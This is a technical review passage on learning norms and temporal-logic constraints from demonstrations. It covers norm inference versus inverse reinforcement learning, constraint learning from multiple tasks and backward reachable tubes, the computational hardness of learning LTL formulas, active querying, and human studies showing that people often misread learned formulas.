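Kasenberg and colleagues applied norm inference to demonstrators that had no norms. The demonstrators moved on a 16-cell grid, where each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in one of the other three. In each of 50 trials, they drew each cell's reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An agent following the optimal policy for those rewards then produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each.

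Norm inference received these demonstrations and one proposition per cell. A planner then computed the policy with the lowest violation cost for each Pareto-efficient formula returned, and ran that policy for another 30 trajectories. The apprentice never saw a reward. In the plotted results, it earned about as much reward as the demonstrator in many cases and less in others.

Kasenberg and colleagues present this as half of a "normative wager". IRL works for demonstrators that seek reward but can fail for those that follow norms that depend on past events. Norm inference is suited to norm followers and, as the grid shows, often does acceptably with reward seekers. An observer who does not know which kind of demonstrator it is watching would therefore do better to look for norms.

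Kasenberg and colleagues argue that a norm can be useful for predicting behavior whether or not the demonstrator follows one. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what an object will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett distinguishes this from treating the object as a physical system or as something designed for a purpose. The intentional stance can yield good predictions even for an object that has no beliefs or desires. For example, a chess player can predict a program's moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen.

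If prediction is the standard, the natural test is to change the environment. Suppose cell 7 in a grid is worth 2, the second-best cell is worth 1.9 and all others are worth 0. The demonstrator spends most of its time in cell 7, and norm inference returns "always in cell 7". If a wall then closes off cell 7, the demonstrator moves to the second-best cell, but the apprentice violates its norm equally everywhere and has no reason to prefer any cell. The true reward predicts the demonstrator's behavior on both grids, while the formula predicts it only on the original. Kasenberg and colleagues tested their apprentices only on the grids where the demonstrations took place.

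The intentional stance does not favor norms over rewards either, because it includes desires. Kasenberg and colleagues respond that describing an agent with a temporal formula attributes to it an explicit objective and memory beyond the state, and that an agent maximizing an ordinary reward has neither. But the demonstrators on the grid had no such memory, so describing them with a formula that refers to the past would attribute to them a memory they lacked.

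A false norm also undermines the reason for wanting explicit norms. If a robot reports that it must always be in cell 7, its owner may take this for a safety rule and make sacrifices to protect it, when the demonstrator merely found that cell slightly more rewarding than another. The error does no harm if the robot only imitates the demonstrator in an unchanged world, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the demonstrator would have given up.

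The wager also doesn't cover demonstrators that have both a reward and norms. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that IRL and norm inference might be used together on some problems, and they identify how to divide the work between them as an open question.

### Varied tasks

In the lawn example, a change of route or surface separated explanations that had agreed. Demonstrations of several tasks under the same norms can separate such explanations systematically. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) used tasks with known costs that share an unknown constraint. They treated lower-cost trajectories that the demonstrator passed up as evidence of what is forbidden, as they did in their later work on formulas. This method would not detect a forbidden part of the lawn that lies on no shortcut, but adding a task whose shortcut crosses that part might reveal it.

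In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) developed a more general method for learning constraints when the rewards are known. For each task, a policy learner maximizes reward within the current constraint. A constraint learner then searches for a single constraint that penalizes these policies as much as possible relative to the experts. With one task, it can succeed by forbidding everything the expert did not do. More tasks make this harder, because the expert on one task will visit places that the expert on another had no reason to visit.

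The method was tested with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could pass through at a penalty. The ten tasks started on the left and ended in different cells of the rightmost column. From one task, the method learned the real walls but also marked 15 of the map's 64 free cells as walls, and these false walls blocked seven of the ten goals. Learning a constraint from each task separately and averaging the results did not help. Learning from all ten tasks together reproduced the wall map once the network's output for each cell was rounded to "wall" or "free".

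Restricting the kinds of constraints that can be learned can make up for having few tasks. For example, Kim and colleagues recovered a speed limit from a single task when the constraint could depend only on speed.

Kim and colleagues show that fully identifying the constraint in a problem with |S| states and |A| actions takes |S| × |A| experts. These experts must all act optimally, all be held back by the constraint, and differ in their behavior in the right way. A grid with 36 cells and four moves would need 144 experts. Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding, so they prove a weaker guarantee. If tasks are drawn at random from some distribution, a moderate number is enough to keep violations low on average over new tasks from the same distribution. That number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but with the square of the episode length.

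Varied tasks can sometimes rule out a fixed penalty. Suppose the rule allows robots to cross the lawn on at most half of their trips, and an optimal robot crosses on exactly half. A penalty can explain this even split only if it makes the robot indifferent between the two routes. That penalty is 2 when the way round takes 4 steps and 6 when it takes 8, so no single penalty fits both tasks, but a limit of one half does. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that a shared penalty may be unable to explain two tasks under the same constraint, even when their rewards are known. Kim and colleagues' method avoids the problem by computing a separate multiplier for each task.

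A rule that nobody ever breaks does not have this advantage. A penalty of 7 explains obedience in both tasks, and a task with a longer detour only raises the lower bound on the penalty. The guarantee for new tasks also holds only if they resemble the old ones, so it does not cover a detour much longer than any in the recordings.

### Shorter formulas

A preference for short formulas can keep a goal from being included in the learned norm, but only if the baseline already explains the goal. Suppose each additional symbol halves a formula's prior probability. "Eventually at the gate" has length 2, "always not on the lawn" has length 3, and joining them with "and" gives a formula of length 6.

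Against the random baseline, extending the shortest formula to include the lawn divides its prior probability by 16. Each recording doubles the longer formula's probability relative to the shorter one, so five recordings are enough to outweigh the prior. Against the reward-seeking baseline, adding the gate to "always not on the lawn" divides the prior probability by 8, but each recording raises the longer formula's relative probability by only about 0.25%, so outweighing the prior would take about 840 recordings. With a dozen recordings, the most probable norm therefore includes the goal under the random baseline and excludes it under the reward-seeking baseline, even though the preference for short formulas is the same.

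If a method learns the reward as well as the norm, the result also depends on whether it penalizes complicated rewards. If it penalizes every symbol in the norm's formula but lets the reward assign any value to any patch of ground without a penalty, the best explanation assigns −3 to the lawn and includes no norm. A method that penalizes the reward's features but not the formula's length is biased toward norms instead. To weigh reward features against formula length, a designer has to decide how many symbols one extra feature is worth, and the demonstrations contain no information about that.

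Norms that depend on the past, such as the hospital rule, are an exception if the reward has no memory. Such a reward cannot explain the behavior, so it has to be credited to the norm, however long the norm's formula is. This exception also results from a restriction on the reward, and using a reward machine, which has memory, would remove that restriction.

### Several agents under the same norms

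The behavior of other agents is also evidence. One robot that goes around the lawn may be doing so to read a sensor, but a private reason like this is a less likely explanation if twenty robots with different errands all go around. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) applies this idea in a learner that assumes the agents around it pursue their own rewards but share one set of norms. The learner infers a norm when those agents seem to act against their own interests.

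Each agent's effective reward is its own reward minus a penalty for every norm it violates, weighted by how strongly it believes in that norm. The learner has a list of 68 candidate norms and a model of how agents plan. For each candidate, it calculates how likely the others' actions would be if they followed that norm, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It learns which norms are in force, but not the agents' rewards or the size of the penalty.

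The test used a simulated orchard where agents eat apples and pollution in a nearby river slows the apples' growth. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as one requiring agents in the cleaner role to clean the river when more than 30% of it was dirty. After 300 steps, the learner had found 83% of the active norms on average. But only 32% of the norms it inferred were real, or roughly four out of thirteen. When only one norm was active, 6% of the inferred norms were real.

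Some of the errors came from what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the learner concluded that nobody was allowed to move when more than 55% of the river was dirty, but nobody had done so only because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. Other errors came from overlapping candidate norms. The learner judged each norm as if it were the only one, so evidence for a rule about 30% dirt also counted as evidence for a similar rule about 40%.

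The learner also missed a real norm, which required farmers to pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner across the orchard to pay, and they often failed. The learner counted these failures as evidence against the norm, so its confidence in the norm reached only 0.4.

A shared norm is easier to distinguish from one agent's taste than from an interest everyone has. If the lawn is muddy and mud slows every robot down, all twenty will go around it even without a rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner can avoid mistaking this for a norm only if its model of the others' rewards and surroundings includes the mud, so it still needs an accurate baseline.

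Groups of learners can also create the norms they infer. In another experiment, three agents started without established norms, tried out possible ones and learned from watching each other. They converged on shared norms, many of which served no purpose. A false norm on the random-reward grid was a mistake about the demonstrator, but these agents made the norms they believed in real by obeying them.

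### When failure is unavoidable

Some behavior reflects the limits of what the demonstrator can do rather than a reward or a norm. A car traveling at 10 meters per second that can brake at up to 5 meters per second squared needs at least 10 meters to stop. If it is heading for a wide wall and has no room to turn, it cannot avoid a crash once the wall is less than 10 meters away. A careful driver therefore never gets into that position, even though the only rule is not to hit the wall.

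*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning includes such positions in the norm. The failure set contains the states in which the agent has already broken the rule. The backward reachable tube contains these states and all others from which the agent can no longer avoid breaking it. The tube depends on the vehicle. With brakes half as strong, the car needs 20 meters to stop, so its tube is larger.

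The argument has two steps. First, avoiding the failure set and avoiding the whole tube lead to the same best policies, because entering the tube always leads to failure. More recordings of the same vehicle therefore cannot show which rule the driver follows. Second, an ideal learner that starts without a constraint and explores somewhat at random will visit every state with some probability. An expert that also explores, but always safely, visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The constraint that best separates the learner from the expert therefore forbids exactly the tube. Demonstrations of many tasks can replace the expert's random exploration if together they cover the safe states.

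Qadri and colleagues checked this with Kim and colleagues' algorithm, using two simulated cars and a round obstacle. One car could change its speed and direction about twice as fast as the other. The demonstrations covered about 200 navigation tasks per car. For both cars, the learned constraint resembled the tube computed by a separate numerical method. The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle, which may explain why earlier experiments, often with agile systems, seemed to recover the true rule. The less agile car's constraint covered a larger area, with some errors where the demonstrations were sparse.

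As a result, constraints transfer better from agile cars to clumsier ones than the reverse. A constraint learned from a very agile car is nearly the true rule, and a clumsier car can work out its own stopping distance from it. A constraint learned from a clumsy car makes an agile one too cautious, because it forbids positions from which the agile car could still stop. A constraint learned from a moderately agile car also makes a clumsier one too cautious, because the clumsier car adds its own margin to the one already in the constraint.

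In temporal logic, the choice of propositions can limit the problem. If the only proposition is "touching the wall", the formula cannot include a stopping distance. ILCL learns distance thresholds, so it could return "stay 20 meters from the wall" instead. Qadri and colleagues suggest building constraints from features that do not depend on the vehicle. They also propose collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. With the two sets of brakes, at 10 meters per second, this would reduce the forbidden distance from 20 meters to 10, and reducing it to the wall itself would require a car that could stop almost at once.

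## How the search for formulas grows with the task

A baseline determines how a learner scores a formula, but the learner still has to find the right formula among the candidates. The hospital and lawn norms have only three or four symbols. Larger tasks increase the number of candidates, the size of each candidate's automaton, and the planning needed to score it.

### Formulas, automata and planning

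Suppose a logic has three propositions, four operators that apply to one formula (not, X, F and G) and four that join two (and, or, if–then and U). It has 3 formulas with one symbol, 12 with two and 84 with three. From there up to 15 symbols, each added symbol multiplies the number of formulas by 7 to 10. The consent norm in the caregiving simulation has three propositions and 15 symbols. There are about 27 trillion formulas of that length, so a program that scored a million per second would take ten months to score them all.

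Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge this exponential growth and expect their genetic search to find simple formulas more readily than complex ones that fit better. One run scores about 5,000 formulas. In CleaningWorld, fewer than 5,000 formulas begin with "always" and are as long as the intended norm, so a run can score many of them. For the consent norm, there are 2.7 trillion such formulas.

Adding numbers to the state has a similar effect. ILCL's starting set, which contains only the simplest formulas, grows from 860 formulas in the navigation tasks to 4,004 in the peg task, whose state has 22 numbers. The formula that Cho and colleagues print for the peg task contains five comparisons, and 22 numbers allow 44 different comparisons, so there are 44⁵, or about 165 million, formulas of that shape before the search sets any thresholds. To save work, they left some of the numbers out of the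 starting set. If the norm depends on one of these, the search can find the norm only if a later random change brings that number in.

The automaton can grow much faster than the formula. For example, the rule "at some point the bell rings, and exactly n steps later the door opens" has n + 4 symbols. Its automaton has to record at which of the last n steps the bell rang, which takes 2ⁿ states, plus one for success. Raising n from 3 to 10 lengthens the formula from 7 symbols to 14, but increases the automaton from 9 states to 1,025. With several norms, the state counts multiply, so ten norms with three automaton states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

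Scoring a formula by its violation cost then requires repeated updates on the product MDP. One update takes time proportional to |S|² × |Q| × |U|, where |S| is the number of world states, |Q| the number of automaton states and |U| the number of actions. For CleaningWorld and an automaton with three states, this is 77² × 3 × 5 = 88,935 operations. At a discount factor of 0.99, reducing the error by a factor of a thousand takes almost 700 updates. The |S|² term assumes that an action can lead to any world state. If each action leads to only a few, a program can skip the rest, and the time grows roughly in proportion to |S|.

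In 2017, a search with the action-based objective took about 6 minutes in SlimChance, which has two states, and about 9 hours 9 minutes in CleaningWorld, which has 77. With the state-based objective, it took about 3 minutes in SlimChance and about 5 hours 19 minutes in CleaningWorld. Kasenberg and Scheutz call scalability the major drawback of their approach and consider the approach "certainly intractable" for much larger worlds. A modern computer would shorten these times, but they would still grow in the same way with the task.

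### What newer systems handle

ILCL reaches larger tasks mainly because it trains one policy per round instead of planning for every formula. Dividing each of the 22 numbers in the peg task into ten levels would produce 10²² states, far too many for the 2017 method. The table shows the size of each task and the length of the formula that Cho and colleagues print for it:

| Task | Numbers in the state | Demonstrations | Steps per demonstration | Symbols in the learned formula |
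|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 and 2 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 6 |
| Wiping | 9 | 100 | 50 | 8 |
| Peg in a shallow hole | 22 | 100 | 30 | 11 |

The search could use every temporal operator, but the reward was known and no demonstration broke the norm, advantages that a joint learner would lack. The largest test in which a cost was also learned was Chou and colleagues' quadrotor task, which had three regions and no required order of visits.

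### Why no fast general method is known

In each round, ILCL must find a formula that accepts one set of sequences and rejects another. Computer scientists have also studied this problem without an MDP or a reward. Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021) were the first to analyze how hard it is, in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*. They showed that finding the shortest such formula is NP-complete for three restricted versions of LTL. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

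Suppose one acceptable recording contains the events a and b, another contains b and c, and a third contains c and d, while an unacceptable recording contains none of them. The shortest formula of the form "eventually a or b or …" that separates them uses as few events as possible while including at least one from each acceptable recording. Here b and c are enough. Finding the smallest such set of events is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete, so the search can become hard with hundreds of events and recordings. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) use this problem in one of their proofs in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*.

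Mascle and colleagues classify every version of LTL that uses some of the operators X, F, G, "and" and "or", without negation or "until". If the set of possible events is fixed, finding the shortest formula is NP-complete whenever the logic contains one of four pairs: X with "and", X with "or", F with "and", or G with "or". The problem is already this hard with two or three kinds of event. If the logic contains none of these pairs, a fast method exists, but the logic is too weak to express most norms. Accepting a longer formula makes the search easier in some cases. For X with "and", a fast method finds a formula at most three times as long as the shortest one.

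Learning full LTL is no easier, as *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) shows for a logic that includes "until". Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, trace the difficulty to operators that join two formulas. Learning LTL is NP-complete when a formula can use any number of these operators, whichever ones the logic allows. Fixing their number in advance makes the problem easy in theory, and solving it then needs very little memory.

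The hospital rule has one such operator and the consent norm has five. Each operator adds a place for another proposition, so with 20 propositions there are 20² = 400 ways to fill the places in the hospital rule and 20⁶ = 64 million in the consent norm. A fixed limit therefore helps in practice only if it is low. These are worst-case results, though, and many actual tasks are much easier.

### Templates, shorter formulas and faster hardware

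The simplest way to shrink the search is to fix the formula's shape. With ten propositions, the template "not a W b" has only 90 instances in which a and b differ, and a program can test them all at once. Texada, a tool for analyzing software logs, takes a template from the user and returns the instances that fit the logs well enough. However, a learner limited to "not a W b" could find the hospital rule but not the consent norm.

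Limiting only a formula's length leaves its shape open, but exhaustive search then reaches its limit at about 8 symbols, according to *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025). Scarlet, an earlier tool that searches only certain kinds of formula, is unreliable above 15 symbols. The paper's tool, Bolt, lists short formulas first and then joins them using only "and" and "or". In this second step, formulas that accept the same recordings are interchangeable. With ten recordings, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets of accepted recordings, so Bolt can discard most of its list.

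The consent norm is a good candidate for this approach because it is equivalent to a 7-symbol norm about consent and an 8-symbol norm about withdrawal, joined by "and". Both are among the 3.9 million formulas of up to 8 symbols, so the search doesn't have to cover the 27 trillion of length 15. A norm that requires visits to ten rooms in a fixed order generally doesn't split this way, and Bolt might return another formula that happens to separate the same recordings.

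Bolt solved 14,374 of 15,595 test problems within a minute each, compared with 11,468 for Scarlet. It did worse than Scarlet on formulas that only require several events to occur in any order. It also does not guarantee finding the shortest formula, which matters for norms because a preference for short formulas often keeps irrelevant conditions out.

Graphics processors (GPUs) can check many formulas in parallel. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey, describes an algorithm by Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger that stores a formula's truth values along each recording as a row of bits. If p is true only at the second and third of four steps, its row is 0110. Moving that row one place left gives 1100, the row for "next p". In Bathie and colleagues' comparison, the GPU algorithm solved 10,948 of 11,038 problems and Bolt solved 10,259. The comparison left out another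 4,557 problems because the GPU algorithm cannot handle recordings of 64 steps or more.

When several formulas have the same truth values throughout the recordings, both programs keep only one. The formula they keep separates the given recordings as well as the others would, but the actual norm can be among those discarded. In the hospital, "permission" and "at the desk" are true at the same steps, so the program might keep "visit the desk before entering" and drop the rule about permission. If nurses later start granting permission by radio, the two rules will require different behavior.

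### Learning from acceptable behavior alone

All these programs need examples of unacceptable behavior, which demonstrations don't provide. Without them, the programs could return the formula "always true", which fits every demonstration. Kasenberg and Scheutz substitute a random baseline for these examples, which requires an MDP, and ILCL uses trained policies, which require a known reward.

Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, learn a formula without an MDP or a reward. The formula must stay within a length limit, accept all the examples, and be as strict as possible, meaning that no other formula meeting the first two conditions accepts only some of the sequences it accepts. Without the length limit, the strictest description would accept only the recorded sequences. The limit therefore determines how far the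 formula generalizes, and the user has to choose it.

Comparing the strictness of two formulas can take a lot of computation. The size of their automata can grow doubly exponentially with formula length, so a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects may be extremely long. The theoretical bound on its length is 2¹⁶ = 65,536 steps for formulas of length 3, and a number with more than 600 digits for length 10. Roy and colleagues' faster algorithm sets the bound to 8 steps, so it no longer guarantees that the result is as strict as possible. They tested it on 12 common patterns, with 10,000 sequences for each, and the learned formula was at least as strict as the true one for five of the patterns.

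Strictness also doesn't distinguish a norm from any other regularity. The method learned from simulated drone flights that a change in yaw (the drone's heading) always comes with a change in roll. This may be due to how the drone turns rather than a rule that anyone follows. A reward-seeking baseline in the same simulator would show the same pattern, so comparing against it would not provide evidence for a norm.

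More recordings of acceptable behavior do not solve the problem, because they can never rule out a formula that is too permissive. Roy and colleagues cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method is guaranteed to eventually identify every LTL formula from acceptable examples alone.

### Asking the demonstrator

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested in 2017 that an apprentice could present the demonstrator with new MDPs and ask for demonstrations there. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, ask for less: a teacher only has to judge whether a sequence is acceptable. Their method learns one formula and no reward. It works as follows:

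1. List all formulas up to a certain length that agree with the teacher's answers so far, and choose one of the shortest as the current hypothesis.
2. Pick a rival from the list and look for a sequence that only one of the two accepts.
3. If there is none, the two are equivalent, so drop the rival. Otherwise ask the teacher about the sequence and remove every formula that disagrees with the answer.
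4. Repeat until no distinguishable rival is left.

In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The learner's hypothesis requires only that a delivery occur at some point after each pickup. The learner queries the teacher about the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", and the teacher answers "no", which refutes the hypothesis. Passive observation might never reveal the error, because a robot that obeys the rule never produces such a sequence.

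The method identified all 36 test formulas, which had 2 to 7 symbols. When it could query any sequence, it needed 16.2 answers on average, including ten about an initial sample. For formulas with 7 symbols, it generated about 3.9 million candidates and needed 20.9 answers. If each answer halved the list, identifying one formula among 3.9 million would take 22 answers, so the queries were about as informative as yes-or-no questions can be.

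A learner that asks few questions can still need a lot of computation, because it has to list the candidate formulas. For one formula with 7 symbols, raising the length limit to 9 produced 31.4 million candidates and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. A version that used a logic solver instead of a stored list needed about 0.6 gigabytes, but it finished only two of eight such runs within ten minutes.

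The teacher can shorten the search by giving hints, such as that something required is missing. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no harm if the learner used them only to decide which candidate formulas to compare first. If the learner used wrong hints to exclude formulas, it found the right one in only 74 or 58 of 100 runs, depending on the type of hint.

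In these tests, the teacher was a program that never made a mistake, and the length limit was always one more than the true formula's length. With a human teacher, a single wrong answer would permanently remove the correct formula from the list.

The answers would also not reveal a norm's weight. A teacher can say that crossing the lawn is unacceptable without saying how long a detour someone should take to avoid it. Kasenberg and Scheutz's proposal requires more work from the demonstrator, but it could provide this information, because the apprentice could lengthen the detour until the demonstrator crossed the lawn.

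## Whether people can read the learned norms

One argument for explicit norms is that people can read and correct them. Arnold and colleagues made this argument against learned rewards, and Kasenberg and Scheutz called their 2017 method interpretable. "Interpretable" can mean that a formula is short, that a reader can tell which behaviors satisfy it, or that a reader can predict from it what the agent will do.

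A formula can have one of these properties without the others. "Not inside U permission" has only four symbols, but a reader who mistakes U for W will believe that the robot may wait outside forever. Even a reader who understands U correctly cannot predict whether the robot will ask for permission after the hospital moves the desk, because that also depends on the reward and the norm's weight.

Researchers have often called formulas interpretable without testing any readers. For *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that describe temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent. In the 25 relevant papers, nobody other than the papers' own authors tried to interpret the formulas. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of six methods, including the one by Chou, Ozay and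 Berenson that learns a formula and a cost together.

### Understanding a formula

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested people who already knew some LTL. They surveyed 57 students in a logic course, 29 researchers, and 11 students from a later year who explained their reasoning aloud. One task was to describe a formula in English, which is what the reader of a learned norm has to do. The 57 students got 23% of these descriptions wrong, the researchers 15%, and the students who reasoned aloud 24%. Writing a formula for an English sentence was harder, with error rates of 47%, 28% and 47%.

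About half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who reasoned aloud, confused U with W. Another common mistake was to add an "always" that the formula did not contain. For example, red → X X X red applies only to the first step, but participants read it as a rule for every step when the red light is on. Some also believed that "red U green" requires the red light to go off when the green one comes on.

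Such mistakes would change what a person expects of a robot. Someone who adds an "always" to open → X closed will expect the robot to close every door, although the formula covers only a door that is open at the start. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, found the same mistake among about 254 users of an online tutor. The users got 23% of 2,261 questions wrong, and their most common error was adding an "always" that the formula didn't contain.

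Demonstrations are finite, so a reader may also need to know how LTL works on finite sequences. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested this with students in a course on the subject and with people at or connected to a research symposium. They also tested newcomers on standard LTL. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers:

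| Respondents | Logic | Judging whether a sequence satisfies a formula | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students, 2023 | finite | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students, 2024 | finite | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium respondents | finite | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 newcomers, before a lecture on LTL | standard | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 newcomers, after the lecture | standard | 20% | 39% | 63% |

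The groups answered different questions, so comparing the rows does not show how much the lecture helped. Within each row, people were best at judging single sequences and worst at writing formulas.

### Judging everything a rule allows

A person who approves a learned norm has to think about every behavior it allows. Siu and colleagues tested this skill with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). In a game of capture the flag on a grid, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a rule for the blue team in signal temporal logic. For each one, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the rule would win, some such plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy the rule.

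Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is above the 33% expected from random guessing among the three answers, but below the 50% that a participant would have averaged by always answering "valid", since half of the rules in the test guaranteed a win.

Participants tended to say that a rule guaranteed a win. They were usually right when it did, but when a rule allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Those more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better (rank correlation 0.28). Participants were very confident in their answers, and just as confident when they were wrong.

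This bias matters for norm learning because learned formulas can be too permissive. In CleaningWorld, for example, a reader of "always eventually clean" would have to notice that the formula lets the robot sit on its charger for a week. The rules in the capture-the-flag test were at most a paragraph long, and Siu told MIT News that any real system's rules would be much longer.

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve readers' judgment by having them work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten rules in a similar game, this time answering only "valid" or "invalid". One group just answered. The other two first had to draw paths that satisfied the rule, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the rule.

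| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Average accuracy was 65% overall, the score someone would get by knowing 30% of the answers and guessing the rest. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to satisfy.

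Drawing correct paths did not always lead to correct answers either. When a rule allowed a loss, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that satisfied the rule. A participant could draw three allowed, winning paths and never look for a losing one. One participant used the better strategy of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the rule would stop it.

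Neither study gave the agent a reward, so participants had to treat all permitted plans alike. An agent with a reward would choose among those plans and might avoid the failures that the rule permits. If it did, the agent would be safer, but the mistake in the rule would be harder to notice.

### A formula that suggests the wrong order

A formula learned by ILCL, Cho and colleagues' method for learning constraints with a known reward, has this problem. In one of their navigation tasks, the true rule was to visit a red region, then a green one, then a blue one:

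F (red ∧ F (green ∧ F blue))

Without its distance thresholds, the published example of a learned formula is

(F blue U green) U red

The brackets don't show whether F applies only to "blue" or to "blue U green", so the formula could mean ((F blue) U green) U red or (F (blue U green)) U red.

Suppose an agent is outside all regions at step 0, in blue at step 1, in green at step 2 and in red at step 3, where the run ends. This is the reverse of the intended order, and it breaks the true rule because the agent visits neither green nor blue after red. The table shows which parts of the learned formula are true at each step:

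| Step | Region | F blue | (F blue) U green | blue U green | F (blue U green) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | true | true | false | true |
| 1 | blue | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | green | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | red | false | false | false | false |

To satisfy the whole formula, the agent must reach red, and the part before "U red" must be true at every earlier step. The agent reaches red at step 3, so that part only has to be true at steps 0, 1 and 2.

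If F applies only to "blue", the part to check is (F blue) U green. It is true at step 2 because the agent is in green. It is true at steps 0 and 1 because the agent reaches green at step 2 and, at both earlier steps, is in blue or will be later. If F applies to "blue U green", the part to check is F (blue U green). It is true at all three steps because the agent is in green at step 2, which makes "blue U green" true there. The formula therefore accepts the reversed run under both bracketings.

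This depends on timing. If the agent spends a step outside all regions between green and red, the run fails both versions, because the agent does not visit green after that step. For an agent that starts outside the regions and spends one step in each, ((F blue) U green) U red allows green at most one step before red and blue at most one step before green. If the regions are more than a step apart, only the intended order satisfies the formula. The other version is equivalent to (F green) U red, so the agent could skip blue.

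Cho and colleagues report that 18.5% of the runs that satisfied the learned formula broke the true rule. This rate fits ((F blue) U green) U red better, because an agent heading for its goal would rarely visit blue unless it had to. Small errors in the thresholds cannot explain most of the violations. The learned thresholds are within 0.001 of the true ones, but the average severity is 0.035 over all runs, or about 0.19 per violating run.

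The agent followed the true rule in more than four in five runs, so someone who watched only a few could easily conclude that it had learned the rule. The mistake would matter more in an environment where the regions are one step apart and the goal is next to red. The reverse order could then be the quickest way to the goal, and the formula would allow it.

Reading the formula may not help either. "Blue until green until red" usually enforces red first and blue last when the regions are far apart, although the wording suggests the opposite order. A reader has to work through the operators step by step to find this out, even though the formula has only six symbols.

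### What a readable formula leaves out

A reader who understands a formula may still not know how the robot decides whether its propositions are true. When Cho and colleagues moved their peg task to a real arm, they used a camera and printed markers to detect the positions of the gripper, peg and hole. The formula contains the distances calculated from these positions, but not how accurate those distances are.

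Suppose the hospital robot uses a neural network to detect permission from a nurse's gestures, and the network has a 1% chance per step of detecting permission that nobody gave. If the robot waits for ten steps, the chance of at least one false detection is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. After a false detection, the robot would enter without permission but record that it had kept the rule, and checking the formula would not reveal the problem.

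Weights are hard to read because a reader cannot predict behavior from them without knowing the discount factor, as with the vacuum robot and the broken glass. If the agent also seeks reward, the reader needs to know the reward and how long a violation lasts as well.

The reward may be stored in a neural network, with thousands of parameters that have no individual meaning. This also limits what a reader can conclude from the list of norms. If the network assigns −3 to crossing the lawn, a joint learner may return no norm about the lawn. Someone who reads only the norms would then wrongly expect the robot to cross, even if every formula in the list is correct and easy to understand.

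### Shorter, more general and plainer rules

Most learners penalize length to keep formulas readable, but a shorter formula can be harder to understand. ILCL's quadratic penalty is 36 for the true rule for the three regions, which has eight symbols, and only 16 for the learned formula, which has six symbols but is harder to understand.

The human studies do not show that shorter formulas are easier to judge. Siu and colleagues used rules with 17 to 49 symbols and found no significant effect of length or nesting on accuracy, though longer rules produced slightly more errors. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of length between 43 and 97 symbols. Neither study covers formulas as short as ILCL's, where the effect might be larger.

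A penalty could instead target constructions that people misread, such as one "until" inside another. Greenman and colleagues' error rates would be a starting point for setting it. But the penalty would also make the search less likely to find a norm that needs such a construction.

Deane and Ray's method learns first-order rules, which are compact and contain no temporal operators for a reader to confuse. To understand a norm about the past, however, the reader has to know what makes a proposition such as "has permission" true. The user study in Deane's thesis provides evidence that it helps to have people involved in building the rules, but building rules is a different skill from predicting behavior from finished ones.

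Translating formulas into plain language may not help people read them more accurately. Siu and colleagues showed some rules as formulas, some as decision trees, and some as indented text with every symbol translated into English. Participants preferred the text but were not significantly more accurate with it. Hurley and colleagues left out translations because earlier studies had found that readers of English versions rely on the habits of everyday language instead of reasoning logically.

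The quality of the translation matters too. Prasad and colleagues' tutor translates formulas with fixed rules, and they acknowledge that some results are confusing. The tutor turns F (n → G z) into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". A clearer version would be "at some step, either n is false or z is true from then on".

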